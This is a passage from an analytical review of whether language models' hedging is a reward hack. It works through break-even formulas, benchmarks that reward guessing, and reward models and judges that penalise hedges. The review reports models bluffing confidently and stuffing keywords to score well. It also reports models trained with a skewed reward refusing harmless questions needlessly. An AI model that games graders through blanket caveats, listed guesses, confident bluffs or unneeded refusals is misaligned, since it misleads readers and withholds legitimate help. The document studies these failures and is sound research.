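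Several studies find that models hedge too little. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), models answered questions for which a retrieved text might contradict what they had learned in training. Hedged answers tended to be less accurate, so readers could use the hedges as a warning, but the Qwen model wrote no hedge word in 67% of its answers, compared with 29% for the Llama model.

Medical notes can also have too few hedges. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, clinicians who reworded passages in AI-drafted notes added hedging more often than they removed it and tended to make the wording less certain. Clinicians who were in the room know what the patient left vague, so these edits are some evidence that the drafts were worded too confidently. But the amount of hedging also differed between specialties, which have their own conventions for expressing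 doubt.

Counting hedges only on wrong answers can't show whether a model hedges more when it is wrong. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) asked models questions that had no answer and counted how many of their incorrect replies mentioned the underlying problem. The share ranged from 42% for Microsoft's Phi to 70% for Claude. A model that raised problems with every question would score 100%, so Claude's higher share doesn't by itself show that it is more candid. To compare the models, we also need to know how often each one raised a false alarm on sound questions.

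*MRI-Eval* is a clearer case of badly placed hedges. An AUROC of 0.50 means that more hedges of the same kind would catch more errors only by also marking right answers at the same rate. The middling phrases in the risk study have a similar effect, because they express some doubt about every prediction. Only this second fault, bad placement, fits the idea of hedging as a reward hack. A model that states most of its errors without hedging is overconfident, and a training score that rewarded hedging for its own sake should have made unhedged errors rarer.

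### What readers do with a hedge

People respond strongly to hedges, even without knowing how reliable they are. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I am certain it's | 96% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
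| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |

Nearly everyone discards a right answer when the last phrase comes before it. Chat models favour this kind of wording. In the same study, they wrote "I'm not sure" 2,338 times, about three times as often as the slightly milder "I'm not entirely sure".

A hedge can still leave people better informed. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) report a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from a language model. When the model expressed uncertainty, especially in the first person, participants relied less on its wrong answers and gave more accurate answers themselves.

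People generally overestimate how accurate language models are, according to UC Irvine's summary (2025) of research done there by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), the researchers studied the difference between a model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them, which they call the calibration gap. They also describe a discrimination gap, the difference between how well models and people can tell right answers from wrong ones. They narrowed both gaps by adjusting the model's explanations to reflect its confidence. A general warning might lower people's confidence to the right average level, but it wouldn't show them which answers to doubt.

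The most direct evidence on this comes from a puzzle experiment. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, one partner sees a target pattern and describes a piece, and an AI partner that can't see the pattern picks one of 24 similar-looking pieces. The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people, who took the first partner's role and decided whether to accept each move. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. Each participant saw one version of its messages:

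| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on errors only | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges where the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. A precise description of the piece alone, without a hedge, cut their acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points because it gave them something to compare with what they had asked for. This suggests that vagueness does harm that can't be measured by counting hedges, since a vague claim gives the reader less to check.

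In the third version, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. This produced the fall in accepted errors from 59% to 34% mentioned in the previous section, and people judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board. No real assistant can place hedges this way, since it would need to know when it was wrong, so the result shows how much good ideal hedging could do.

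For the fourth version, the researchers asked the AI how likely each piece was to be the intended one and added a hedge whenever it spread its probabilities widely. This version hedged 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. The AI was wrong about 64% of the time, so hedges placed at random would have marked errors almost as often.

People still took these hedges seriously. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% on the 13 hedged moves that were right, but only from 57% to 41% on the 29 that were wrong. The first drop comes from a small sample, and the researchers report it descriptively, without a significance test. Overall, the fourth version did not differ significantly from the description alone. Even so, the larger drop on right moves is worrying, because people had no way to tell a misplaced hedge from a good one.

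Accepting a right move and rejecting a wrong one can both be counted as good decisions. By a rough calculation using the AI's actual accuracy, people made good decisions about 56% of the time with the description alone, 67% with hedges on errors, and 54% with the AI's own hedges. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong moves at the same rates, they would have made good decisions 75% of the time with the description alone and only 59% with the AI's own hedges. Poorly placed hedges do more harm as an assistant improves, because more of them fall on right answers. However, people might well learn to trust a more accurate assistant, which would change the rates at which they accept its moves. The participants were also judging recordings, where a bad decision had no consequences.

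Readers who doubt an answer because of a hedge also need another way to find the right one. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020), described in the puzzle paper's review of earlier work, people saw an AI's confidence in each recommendation. They accepted the confident recommendations more often, but their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. An informative hedge on a medical question is much more useful to someone who can ask a doctor than to someone who can only guess.

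Showing uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on single words, on the relations between parts of an answer, and on the whole answer. Marks on single words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting errors. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links, run fewer web searches, and report relying more on the AI. Some people may have taken the marks to mean that the AI had already checked the answer for them.

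*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, reports a similar problem with three other ways of making people more careful. Each reduced overreliance in some settings, but they generally didn't help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after making a poor choice. It is therefore easier to reduce people's trust in AI advice than to help them trust the right advice, and measuring only whether they accept fewer wrong answers can make a general loss of trust look like better judgment.

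### Whether blanket caveats are harmless

A natural defence of blanket caveats is that they do no harm: careful readers take more care and everyone else skips them. The defence is weakest for readers who do take notice. Suppose that a caveat on every answer leads people to reject an extra share d of the answers, regardless of whether they are right. If accepting a right answer is worth B to the reader, and accepting a wrong one costs C, then the average gain from the caveat at an error rate of e is

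d × (e × C − (1 − e) × B)

With an error rate of 30%, a blanket caveat helps only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 2.3 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. More generally, it helps only where people would do better, on average, to reject the assistant's answers than to accept them. That can be true of a risky medical question put to a weak model. It was also true of the original puzzle messages, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, since people accepted almost four in five moves from an AI that was usually wrong. For a mostly accurate assistant answering everyday questions, the same caveat would make people reject many right answers to avoid a few wrong ones.

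Readers who skip caveats avoid that loss, but they may also skip useful warnings. The closest evidence comes from computer security, where browsers and email programs have shown people warnings for decades. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) notes that most quantitative studies found people dismissing these warnings more often than is desirable. Some of those studies attribute this to habituation, in which people respond less to a warning the more often they see it. Others attribute it to people misunderstanding the warnings, which would call for clearer warnings rather than fewer.

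*Safety Nudges* (2026) applies this to chatbots. It tested a browser extension that warns people about risks in their conversations with ChatGPT or Claude, and it recommends putting serious concerns first and limiting redundant warnings. It also says longer trials are needed to learn whether people keep paying attention once the tool is no longer new. Hedges might lose their effect differently from security warnings. A browser warning interrupts people and has to be dismissed, whereas a hedge is part of a sentence they are already reading, which may make it less annoying but easier to overlook.

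Assistants give caveats often enough for people to get used to them. Sadi and colleagues asked their five models 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. Between 90% and 99% of the answers contained a safety caveat, depending on how the user was described. Caveats are to be expected in answers to questions like these, so the rate isn't evidence of padding.

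Some people may take a disclaimer as a reason to trust a text. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short texts on finance, medicine and AI, with a standard disclaimer in one of three places or no disclaimer. Average trust was 3.9 out of 5. One participant wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information.

This is weak evidence that disclaimers backfire. The study was small and relied on participants' own ratings of how much the disclaimer had influenced them. People who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.1 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.3 from people who saw a prominent banner, so the question can't have measured influence well. Todkar also suggests that people have learned to ignore such banners, but the experiment didn't vary how often anyone saw one. The evidence for habituation therefore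 still comes mainly from research on security warnings, while the evidence that misplaced hedges turn people away from right answers comes from experiments with AI.

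## Which scoring makes uninformative hedging pay

The argument that empty hedging is a reward hack has three premises:

1. Graders take off fewer points for a wrong answer when it contains a hedge.
2. Graders take off few points, or none, for a hedge on a right answer.
3. Training makes a model more likely to use any wording that raises its average score.

"Graders" here means human raters, reward models, judges and programs that check answers. Even if all three premises are true, they establish only for some combinations of scoring and model that the model will come to hedge whether or not its answers are true.

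### The break-even point

Suppose a model has chosen its answer and can either state it plainly or put "I think" in front. The answer has a probability q of being right. A hedge costs c points on a right answer and saves s points on a wrong one. If a plain right answer scores 1 and a plain wrong answer scores 0, the possible scores are:

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0 |
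| Hedged | 1 − c | s |

The plain wording scores q on average, and the hedged wording scores q(1 − c) + (1 − q)s. The hedge raises the average score when

(1 − q) × s > q × c, or equivalently q < s / (s + c)

The points for the answer itself cancel out, so the condition is the same on any scale. The ratio of s to c sets the threshold, and their size determines how strong the incentive is.

In this formula, q is how often answers of that kind are right, which may differ from the model's stated confidence. If a model states 90% confidence in a group of answers but only 60% of them are right, q is 60%, and training depends on that figure.

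To see what different thresholds do, take a model that answers 300 questions. It is 30% sure of 100 answers, 60% sure of another 100 and 90% sure of the rest, and it is right exactly that often, so it makes 120 mistakes. If it hedges whenever that pays, the results are:

| Scoring | Threshold | Answers hedged | Wrong if hedged | Wrong if unhedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5, c = 0.05 | 0.91 | 300 | 40% | – |
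| s = 0.5, c = 0.5 | 0.50 | 100 | 70% | 25% |
| s = 0.05, c = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 | – | 40% |

When hedging a correct answer lowers the score by only 0.05, the model hedges every answer, so the hedges give the reader no information. The same would happen with any model whose confidence always lies between 60% and 90%. When hedging raises the score of a wrong answer by as much as it lowers the score of a correct one, the hedges mark the answers most likely to be wrong. When it raises the score of a wrong answer by only 0.05 and lowers the score of a correct one by 0.5, hedging almost never improves the model's expected score, and the reader gets no warning of its 120 mistakes.

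Equal values of s and c don't guarantee informative hedges, though. A model that is always between 60% and 90% sure would never hedge under that scoring, because its confidence never falls below the 50% threshold. For its hedges to be informative, the threshold would have to lie between 60% and 90%, and s = 0.3 with c = 0.1 would put it at 75%. No single ratio suits every model. A stronger model that was 95% sure of half its answers would state those plainly even if c were only 0.05, so its remaining hedges would become informative without any change in the scoring. OpenAI's 2025 ranking of outcomes puts a hedged right answer below a plain right one and a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one, which makes both s and c positive but doesn't set the threshold.

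If the model with 300 questions couldn't distinguish its strong answers from its weak ones, it would assign every answer a 60% chance of being right. It would then hedge every answer if the threshold was above 60% and none if it was below, so no choice of s and c could make its hedges informative.

Scoring a long answer as a whole can also reward uninformative hedging. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, each 95% likely to be right, and the grader marks the whole answer wrong if any claim is false. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 claims are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Even with s equal to c, the expected score is higher if the answer ends with "some of these details may be inaccurate", although hedging any one claim would lower the expected score if each were scored separately. The caveat may correctly suggest that the answer contains a mistake, but it doesn't help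 the reader find it.

### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A wrong answer then scores 0 with or without a hedge, so s is 0. If the grader withholds credit from hedged right answers, c is positive, the threshold is 0, and the model scores best by never hedging. If the grader ignores the hedge, c is also 0 and hedging doesn't change the score. Abstaining always scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the model does best to guess, however unsure it is.

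Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this incentive to explain why assistants state falsehoods with confidence. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Pretraining makes some such errors likely, because a model can't work out a birthday from a pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

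Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the researchers argue that right-or-wrong tests discourage this, just as exams encourage students to bluff. They compare two imaginary models with the same knowledge. Model A signals uncertainty when unsure, and Model B always guesses. Some of Model B's guesses will be right by luck, so it gets the higher score. They prove the general case by noting that, whatever the model believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, and an abstention has none.

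"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the exception, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the rubric may still put "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, gives a real example of two models like A and B. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but answered more than three quarters of the questions incorrectly. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

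The 2026 version also reports an experiment with a simple way to reduce errors. A model answers each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, compares its two answers, and declines if they disagree. The published scores imply that this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%. But its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, because it declined some questions it would have got right. A developer who chose by accuracy would therefore keep the original model, which made about three times as many errors. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same trade-off.

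Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how a test scores mistakes. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a mistake loses L points, abstaining avoids losing L points when the answer would have been wrong and gives up 1 point when it would have been right. The break-even formula gives a threshold of L / (L + 1), so with a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. When the researchers stated the rule in the prompt, checking two answers improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried. With no penalty, the model picked the better of the two answers instead of declining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. Telling a model the penalty for mistakes therefore isn't enough to make it decline as often as it should.

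The experiment shows that accuracy scores favour a model that guesses, but the researchers didn't train a model on those scores. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) provides some evidence about training. It reports that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards often worsens calibration and makes models give more wrong answers in other subjects. Sadi and colleagues found behaviour that fits the same explanation, though they didn't test what caused it. When they removed a key detail from a question, their five models asked for clarification or declined only 34% of the time and otherwise guessed.

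Before the final analysis, the researchers found that both raters had marked many requests for clarification as incorrect answers, although the rubric had a separate category for them. The researchers had to relabel 247 replies. Raters can therefore grade replies as simply right or wrong even when the people who design a test are trying to avoid it.

Kalai and colleagues consider only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and they acknowledge that this leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess…". Their account explains why a model would bluff, but not why it would hedge too much. If graders deny credit to hedged answers, the account predicts that models will hedge too little.

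### How often current models guess

In November 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. The firm argued that grading without such a penalty gives models, and the companies that train them, an incentive to attempt every question. All but three of the models tested at launch were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

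The test's "hallucination rate" measures guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test, it is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

This rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in October, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11%. A model that knows a lot can still guess when it doesn't know the answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 70% of those it didn't get right.

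Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate of OpenAI's models had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the October rates, because the October version of the test dropped the questions that models found too easy. The wide range between companies suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a developer trains its models. But the rate doesn't show how many wrong answers contained a hedge.

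Some leaderboards have also started to penalize guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights accuracy on this test at 10% of the firm's overall index and avoidance of guessing at 5%. The 5% weight has a larger effect than its size suggests. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Answering one of the declined questions would add about 0.036 points to the index if the answer were right and subtract 0.125 if it were wrong. The break-even formula gives 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.036), so this model should decline whenever it is less than about 78% sure.

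Under the same definition, a partial answer doesn't count as wrong, so a reply vague enough to be labeled partial lowers the guessing rate as much as an abstention does.

### A reward that favoured refusal

Developers can also make caution pay too well. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately built a reward of this kind to see what models would learn from it. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads both images and text, to decide whether to answer a question about a picture or refuse it as unsafe. The reward detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and gave these points:

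| Type of question | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

On ambiguous questions, a refusal earned 1.5 points more than an answer, whatever the picture showed. But the reference answers for these questions each combined a normal answer with a brief safety note, so the researchers wanted something closer to an informative hedge.

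The scores in the other two rows also favour refusal. Refusing gains 6 points on a risky question and loses 3 on a harmless one, so a model that can't tell which kind it has been given scores higher on average by refusing unless the question is more than 6 / (6 + 3), or 67%, likely to be harmless. The reward also took off 0.01 points per word, so a 100-word answer lost a full point while a short refusal lost very little.

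After training, a much larger model judged each output against the picture and the reference answer. It counted an output as reward hacking if, for example, it refused without need or was safe but unhelpful. The researchers repeated the training with a revised reward that gave −0.2 for refusing an ambiguous question and +0.5 for answering it, and that added points for using words from the reference answer. The shares of outputs that counted as hacking were:

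| Model size | Original reward, clear questions | Original reward, ambiguous added | Revised reward, clear questions | Revised reward, ambiguous added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 42.6% | 48.1% | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| 4 billion parameters | 33.2% | 39.3% | 16.6% | 19.9% |

The smallest model's reward kept rising during training on the clear questions while the quality of its answers fell. Larger models hacked less, but under the original reward even the largest, with 32 billion parameters, answered 54.9% of clear questions worse than it had before reinforcement learning.

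Adding ambiguous questions increased both refusals and hacking under the original reward, which gave 2.0 points for refusing them. Hacking also rose under the revised reward, which penalized those refusals. For the smallest model, the increase was 5.1 percentage points under the revised reward and 5.5 under the original. Ambiguous questions therefore seem to increase hacking whether the reward favors or penalizes refusing them, perhaps partly because the researchers added them to the test as well as to the training.

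The drop in hacking between the two rewards is better evidence that the points mattered, but the revision changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much the points for refusing ambiguous questions contributed. The hacks were also refusals, which are easier to detect and reward than a misplaced "probably".

### Listing several answers

A model can also protect itself by giving more than one answer. In the earlier example of the small yellow birds, an assistant thought there was a 50% chance that they were warblers and a 30% chance that they were goldfinches. Whether it pays to name both depends on how a program checks the reply:

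- A program that requires an exact match gives "warblers or goldfinches" no points, so the assistant should name only warblers and expect 0.5 points.
- A program that looks for the right name anywhere in the reply gives the pair an average of 0.8 points. Naming the second bird never costs anything, so c is 0 and the assistant should keep adding birds.
- A program that divides the point by the number of birds named gives the pair an average of 0.4 points. The assistant again does best to name only its first choice, because the average chance of several candidates can't exceed the chance of the likeliest one.

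Exact matching also gives no credit to answers that are honest but vague. Kalai and colleagues describe a student who doesn't know a date and writes "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". The season may be all the student knows, but a program that checks for an exact date would give that answer no points.

The revised reward from Yao and colleagues shows how easily a checker can favour lists. It gave up to 3 points according to how many words of the reference answer appeared in the reply, and the only penalty for an extra word was 0.01 points for length. If the reference answer were a single word, such as "goldfinches", adding a guess with a 10% chance of matching it would gain 0.3 points on average and lose 0.01. The real reference answers were longer, so each matching word earned less.

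In a further version, the researchers rewarded replies for mentioning objects in the picture, again by matching words, and penalized words that appeared in neither the reference answer nor the list of objects. Hacking rose by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points at all four model sizes, which they attribute to "keyword stuffing", or mentioning objects without using them to answer the question. When a model judged whether replies to chart questions drew on the picture, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

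These differences are small, since 2.2 points on 320 test questions is about seven replies, although the rise at every size makes chance a less likely explanation. The objects in the picture also weren't rival answers to the question, so the result is only indirect evidence that a model would learn to list warblers, goldfinches and every other yellow bird.

### Objections to the premises

A program that checks only the final answer does not go easier on hedged mistakes. Leniency toward hedged mistakes can also matter less when graders overlook mistakes. In the break-even formula, q is the chance that the grader will mark the answer right, whether or not it is right, and Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes accept a wrong bluff. Suppose that s is 0.5 and c is 0.1, which puts the threshold at 83%, and that a model is right 80% of the time. Hedging scores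 better if the grader catches every mistake, but plain answers score better if the grader misses half of them, because q rises to 90%. Careless fact-checking can therefore encourage bluffing more than hedging.

Penalizing hedged mistakes less isn't a flaw in itself either. If s were 0, a model would have no reason to mark its doubtful answers, and any penalty for hedging would discourage useful hedges along with empty ones. Scoring that encourages informative hedges has to make the first premise true, so the argument depends more on the second premise, about the penalty for hedging a right answer.

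That cost has to be very low if the model is usually right. Rearranging the formula, a hedge pays only when c / s is less than (1 − q) / q:

| Chance that the answer is right | Hedging pays if c is less than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2/3 of s |
| 90% | 1/9 of s |
| 95% | 1/19 of s |
| 99% | 1/99 of s |

On easy questions, plain answers should score higher than hedged ones if graders find hedges even slightly annoying. Raters' preference for an authoritative tone could easily have this effect. The premise that uninformative hedging is rewarded is therefore more plausible for hard questions than for easy ones, such as whether water boils at a lower temperature on Mount Everest.

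This objection may not hold, for two reasons. First, some graders may reward hedges even on right answers, as a rubric that gives points for "I think" would. In that case c is negative, and hedging raises the score however sure the model is. Second, a model may learn to hedge on hard questions and then hedge on easy ones too, because it can't tell them apart well enough.

Training usually stops short of the highest possible score, so the premise about training also needs qualifying. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only wording that the model already produces sometimes, which easily includes hedges because they are common in human writing. But the penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens small incentives, and the incentive to hedge shrinks as the model becomes more sure. With s = 0.5 and c = 0.05, a hedge gains an average of 0.335 points when the model is 30% sure, 0.17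 points when it is 60% sure, and only 0.005 points when it is 90% sure.

Suppose the model with 300 questions starts by hedging 20% of its answers at every level of confidence, and that β, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1. The exact solution from the first section multiplies the odds of hedging by exp(gain/β). The model then hedges 88% of the answers it is 30% sure of, 58% of those it is 60% sure of, and 21% of those it is 90% sure of. Hedged answers are wrong 52% of the time and unhedged ones 25%, so training has made the hedges informative even though this scoring was supposed to make them uninformative. If β were 0.001, the model would hedge 97% of even its surest answers, and readers could learn very little from the hedges.

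A model that knows which of its answers are weak will therefore hedge nearly all of them only if the gain from a hedge is large compared with β. The refusal reward easily met that condition, with a gap of 1.5 points on ambiguous questions and a β of 0.04. The training algorithm also matters. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for a near miss and −1 for almost everything else. After training with RLOO, 67–68% of outputs counted as hacking, compared with 48–53% for GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others the model wrote for the same question. The same reward can also affect two models quite differently. With a third algorithm, DAPO, the share fell from 67% for the smallest model to 46% for one with 8 billion parameters.

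## Whether raters, reward models and judges favour hedges

The case for hedging as a reward hack assumes that graders penalize a wrong answer less when it contains a hedge, so s in the previous section's notation must be positive. In most tests that scored the same answer with and without a hedge, the hedge lowered the score of both wrong and right answers. This makes s negative and c positive, so a hedge lowers the score however unsure the model is. The evidence is more mixed for answers that are vague but contain no hedge, and for reward models trained on comparisons in which the winning answer tends to contain more hedges.

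### Early evidence of a penalty for hedging

*Relying on the Unreliable*, the 2024 study that measured how readers respond to hedging phrases, also looked for the cause of models' overconfidence. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, usually with instructions to state how certain they were, and found that 47% of the answers worded with certainty were wrong. They then compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training. The preference-trained versions wrote more phrases of certainty, such as "I'm confident", than phrases of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", while the versions without preference training wrote more phrases of doubt.

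The same researchers tested a small open reward model on questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with a phrase expressing certainty scored 0.82, and replies with one expressing doubt scored −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful replies means raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

Real raters were much less one-sided. In the comparisons used to train this reward model, phrases of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Raters chose doubtful texts 9% less often than plain ones, and they chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with phrases of certainty. The reward model also lowered scores by 3.21 points for certainty, so more than half of its penalty for doubt may be a penalty for adding any words to a bare answer.

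A slight dislike of hedges among raters can have a large effect. If they choose the hedged version of an answer 45% of the time, the reward model learns a penalty of about 0.2 points. With the settings from the first section's example, that penalty would lower the share of hedged answers from 20% to 3%.

Reward models also tend to prefer answers that end with a high confidence score. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to pairs of good and bad answers from a benchmark for reward models. Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher number, even when the answer was the bad one of its pair. When the good answer had a low number and the bad one a high number, the reward models picked the bad answer much more often than they did without the numbers.

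Leng and colleagues also asked language models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The ratings covered much of the scale before preference training and clustered near the top afterwards. But Tian and colleagues, in 2023 work cited by Ulmer and colleagues, found that models' stated numerical confidence was better calibrated after preference training, although the probabilities the models assigned to their own text had become less reliable.

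### Training with a corrected reward

To test whether a reward for sounding confident makes models overconfident, Leng and colleagues corrected the reward. Their first method, PPO-M, retrains an existing reward model on four versions of each comparison: the chosen answer with a high and a low confidence score, and the rejected answer with a high and a low one. The retraining minimizes

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

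Here R is the reward model's score, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. The first term shrinks as high confidence adds more to the score of a chosen answer, and the second shrinks as low confidence adds more to the score of a rejected one. Low confidence then lowers the scores of good answers and raises the scores of bad ones, which makes both c and s positive.

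The researchers then trained models on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score, using either the original reward model or the corrected one. Models trained with the corrected one were better calibrated. This is close to the ideal experiment, which would train two copies of a model and change only how the reward treats hedges, so it is good evidence that the reward is a cause. On a set of school mathematics problems, PPO-M reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points for one Llama 3 model, and the model's accuracy rose by 2.73 points.

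A second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores during training:

adjusted score = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

In this formula, r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, the average is a running mean of recent scores, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 3 receives 4.6 points if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.4 if it stated 10%. An answer that scores −1 receives −2.6 points with 90% confidence and 0.6 with 10%.

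PPO-C also improved calibration, but its formula doesn't reward the model for reporting its confidence accurately. The adjusted score is linear in the stated confidence, so a model whose expected score is even slightly above average does best by stating 100%. Both methods also use the reward model's score or the raters' opinion of an answer in place of its accuracy. If raters like a false answer, the correction teaches the model to state it confidently.

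### Newer reward models

Newer reward models still penalize hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the one from *Relying on the Unreliable* and the leader of RewardBench 2, a widely used ranking of reward models. In answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, they replaced "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a good reward model should score a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. OpenAI's 2025 document ranks these four outcomes in the same order.

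All five reward models got the bottom of this ranking wrong, scoring plain wrong answers above hedged wrong answers significantly more often than the reverse. When the right answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one also fell, by an average of 22.6%. A model trained on such scores would do best to state its guesses as facts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the same incentive for models to replace hedged answers with confident-sounding ones, whether or not they are sure.

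Fein and colleagues removed much of the penalty without retraining the reward models. They gave each model many answers, each with and without the hedge, and recorded the internal numbers from which the model computes its score. They took the average difference between the two versions' numbers as the direction that represents hedging, then removed the part of each answer's numbers that lay along it.

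The correction raised the scores of hedged answers overall, but not equally across questions. Reward models now scored plain answers above hedged ones on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and below hedged ones where they had ranked them wrongly. The reward models therefore had some information about which questions were hard for them, which the penalty had obscured. The corrected score may still be a poor guide to the assistant's own uncertainty, since an assistant may have information its reward model lacks.

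Developers could also overcorrect. In the same tests, the oldest reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, favoured short answers so strongly that they sometimes picked a short wrong answer over a long right one. Correcting a reward model's bias against hedges could similarly make it favour them, though Fein and colleagues didn't report this for their own correction.

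### Judges that mark hedged answers down

Judges have shown the same bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested it on factual questions that people had already marked. The researchers added common phrases of doubt to the answers without changing their content, and gave each judge the question, the correct answer and the answer to grade. For 1,000 answers written by GPT-4, of which 844 were right, two of the judges accepted these shares as correct:

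| Judge | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |

If an accepted answer earns one point, these figures give values for the break-even formula. With the smaller judge, a hedge lowers the score of a right answer by 0.47 points and that of a wrong answer by 0.40, so c is 0.47 and s is −0.40. With the larger judge, c is 0.03 and s is −0.08. Under either judge, a model would lose points by hedging, whatever its chance of being right.

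With the hedges added, both judges rejected more wrong answers, but mainly because they rejected more answers of every kind. The smaller judge's overall accuracy fell from 87% to 54%, and the larger one's from 91% to 89%. Some of the added phrases were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a weak judge might easily mistake an answer that starts this way for a refusal.

The researchers also tested judges on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and found a similar bias. When they added hedges to a stronger model's answers and compared them with a weaker model's, the judges switched their preference to the weaker model in more than 30% of cases. The study's human judges, by contrast, went by whether an answer was correct and weren't swayed by the hedges.

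The study's judges, which also included GPT-4o, date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones were less sensitive to hedges. Current judges may therefore penalise hedged correct answers less. That wouldn't mean they reward hedging, and the larger Llama judge still gave hedged wrong answers less credit than unhedged ones.

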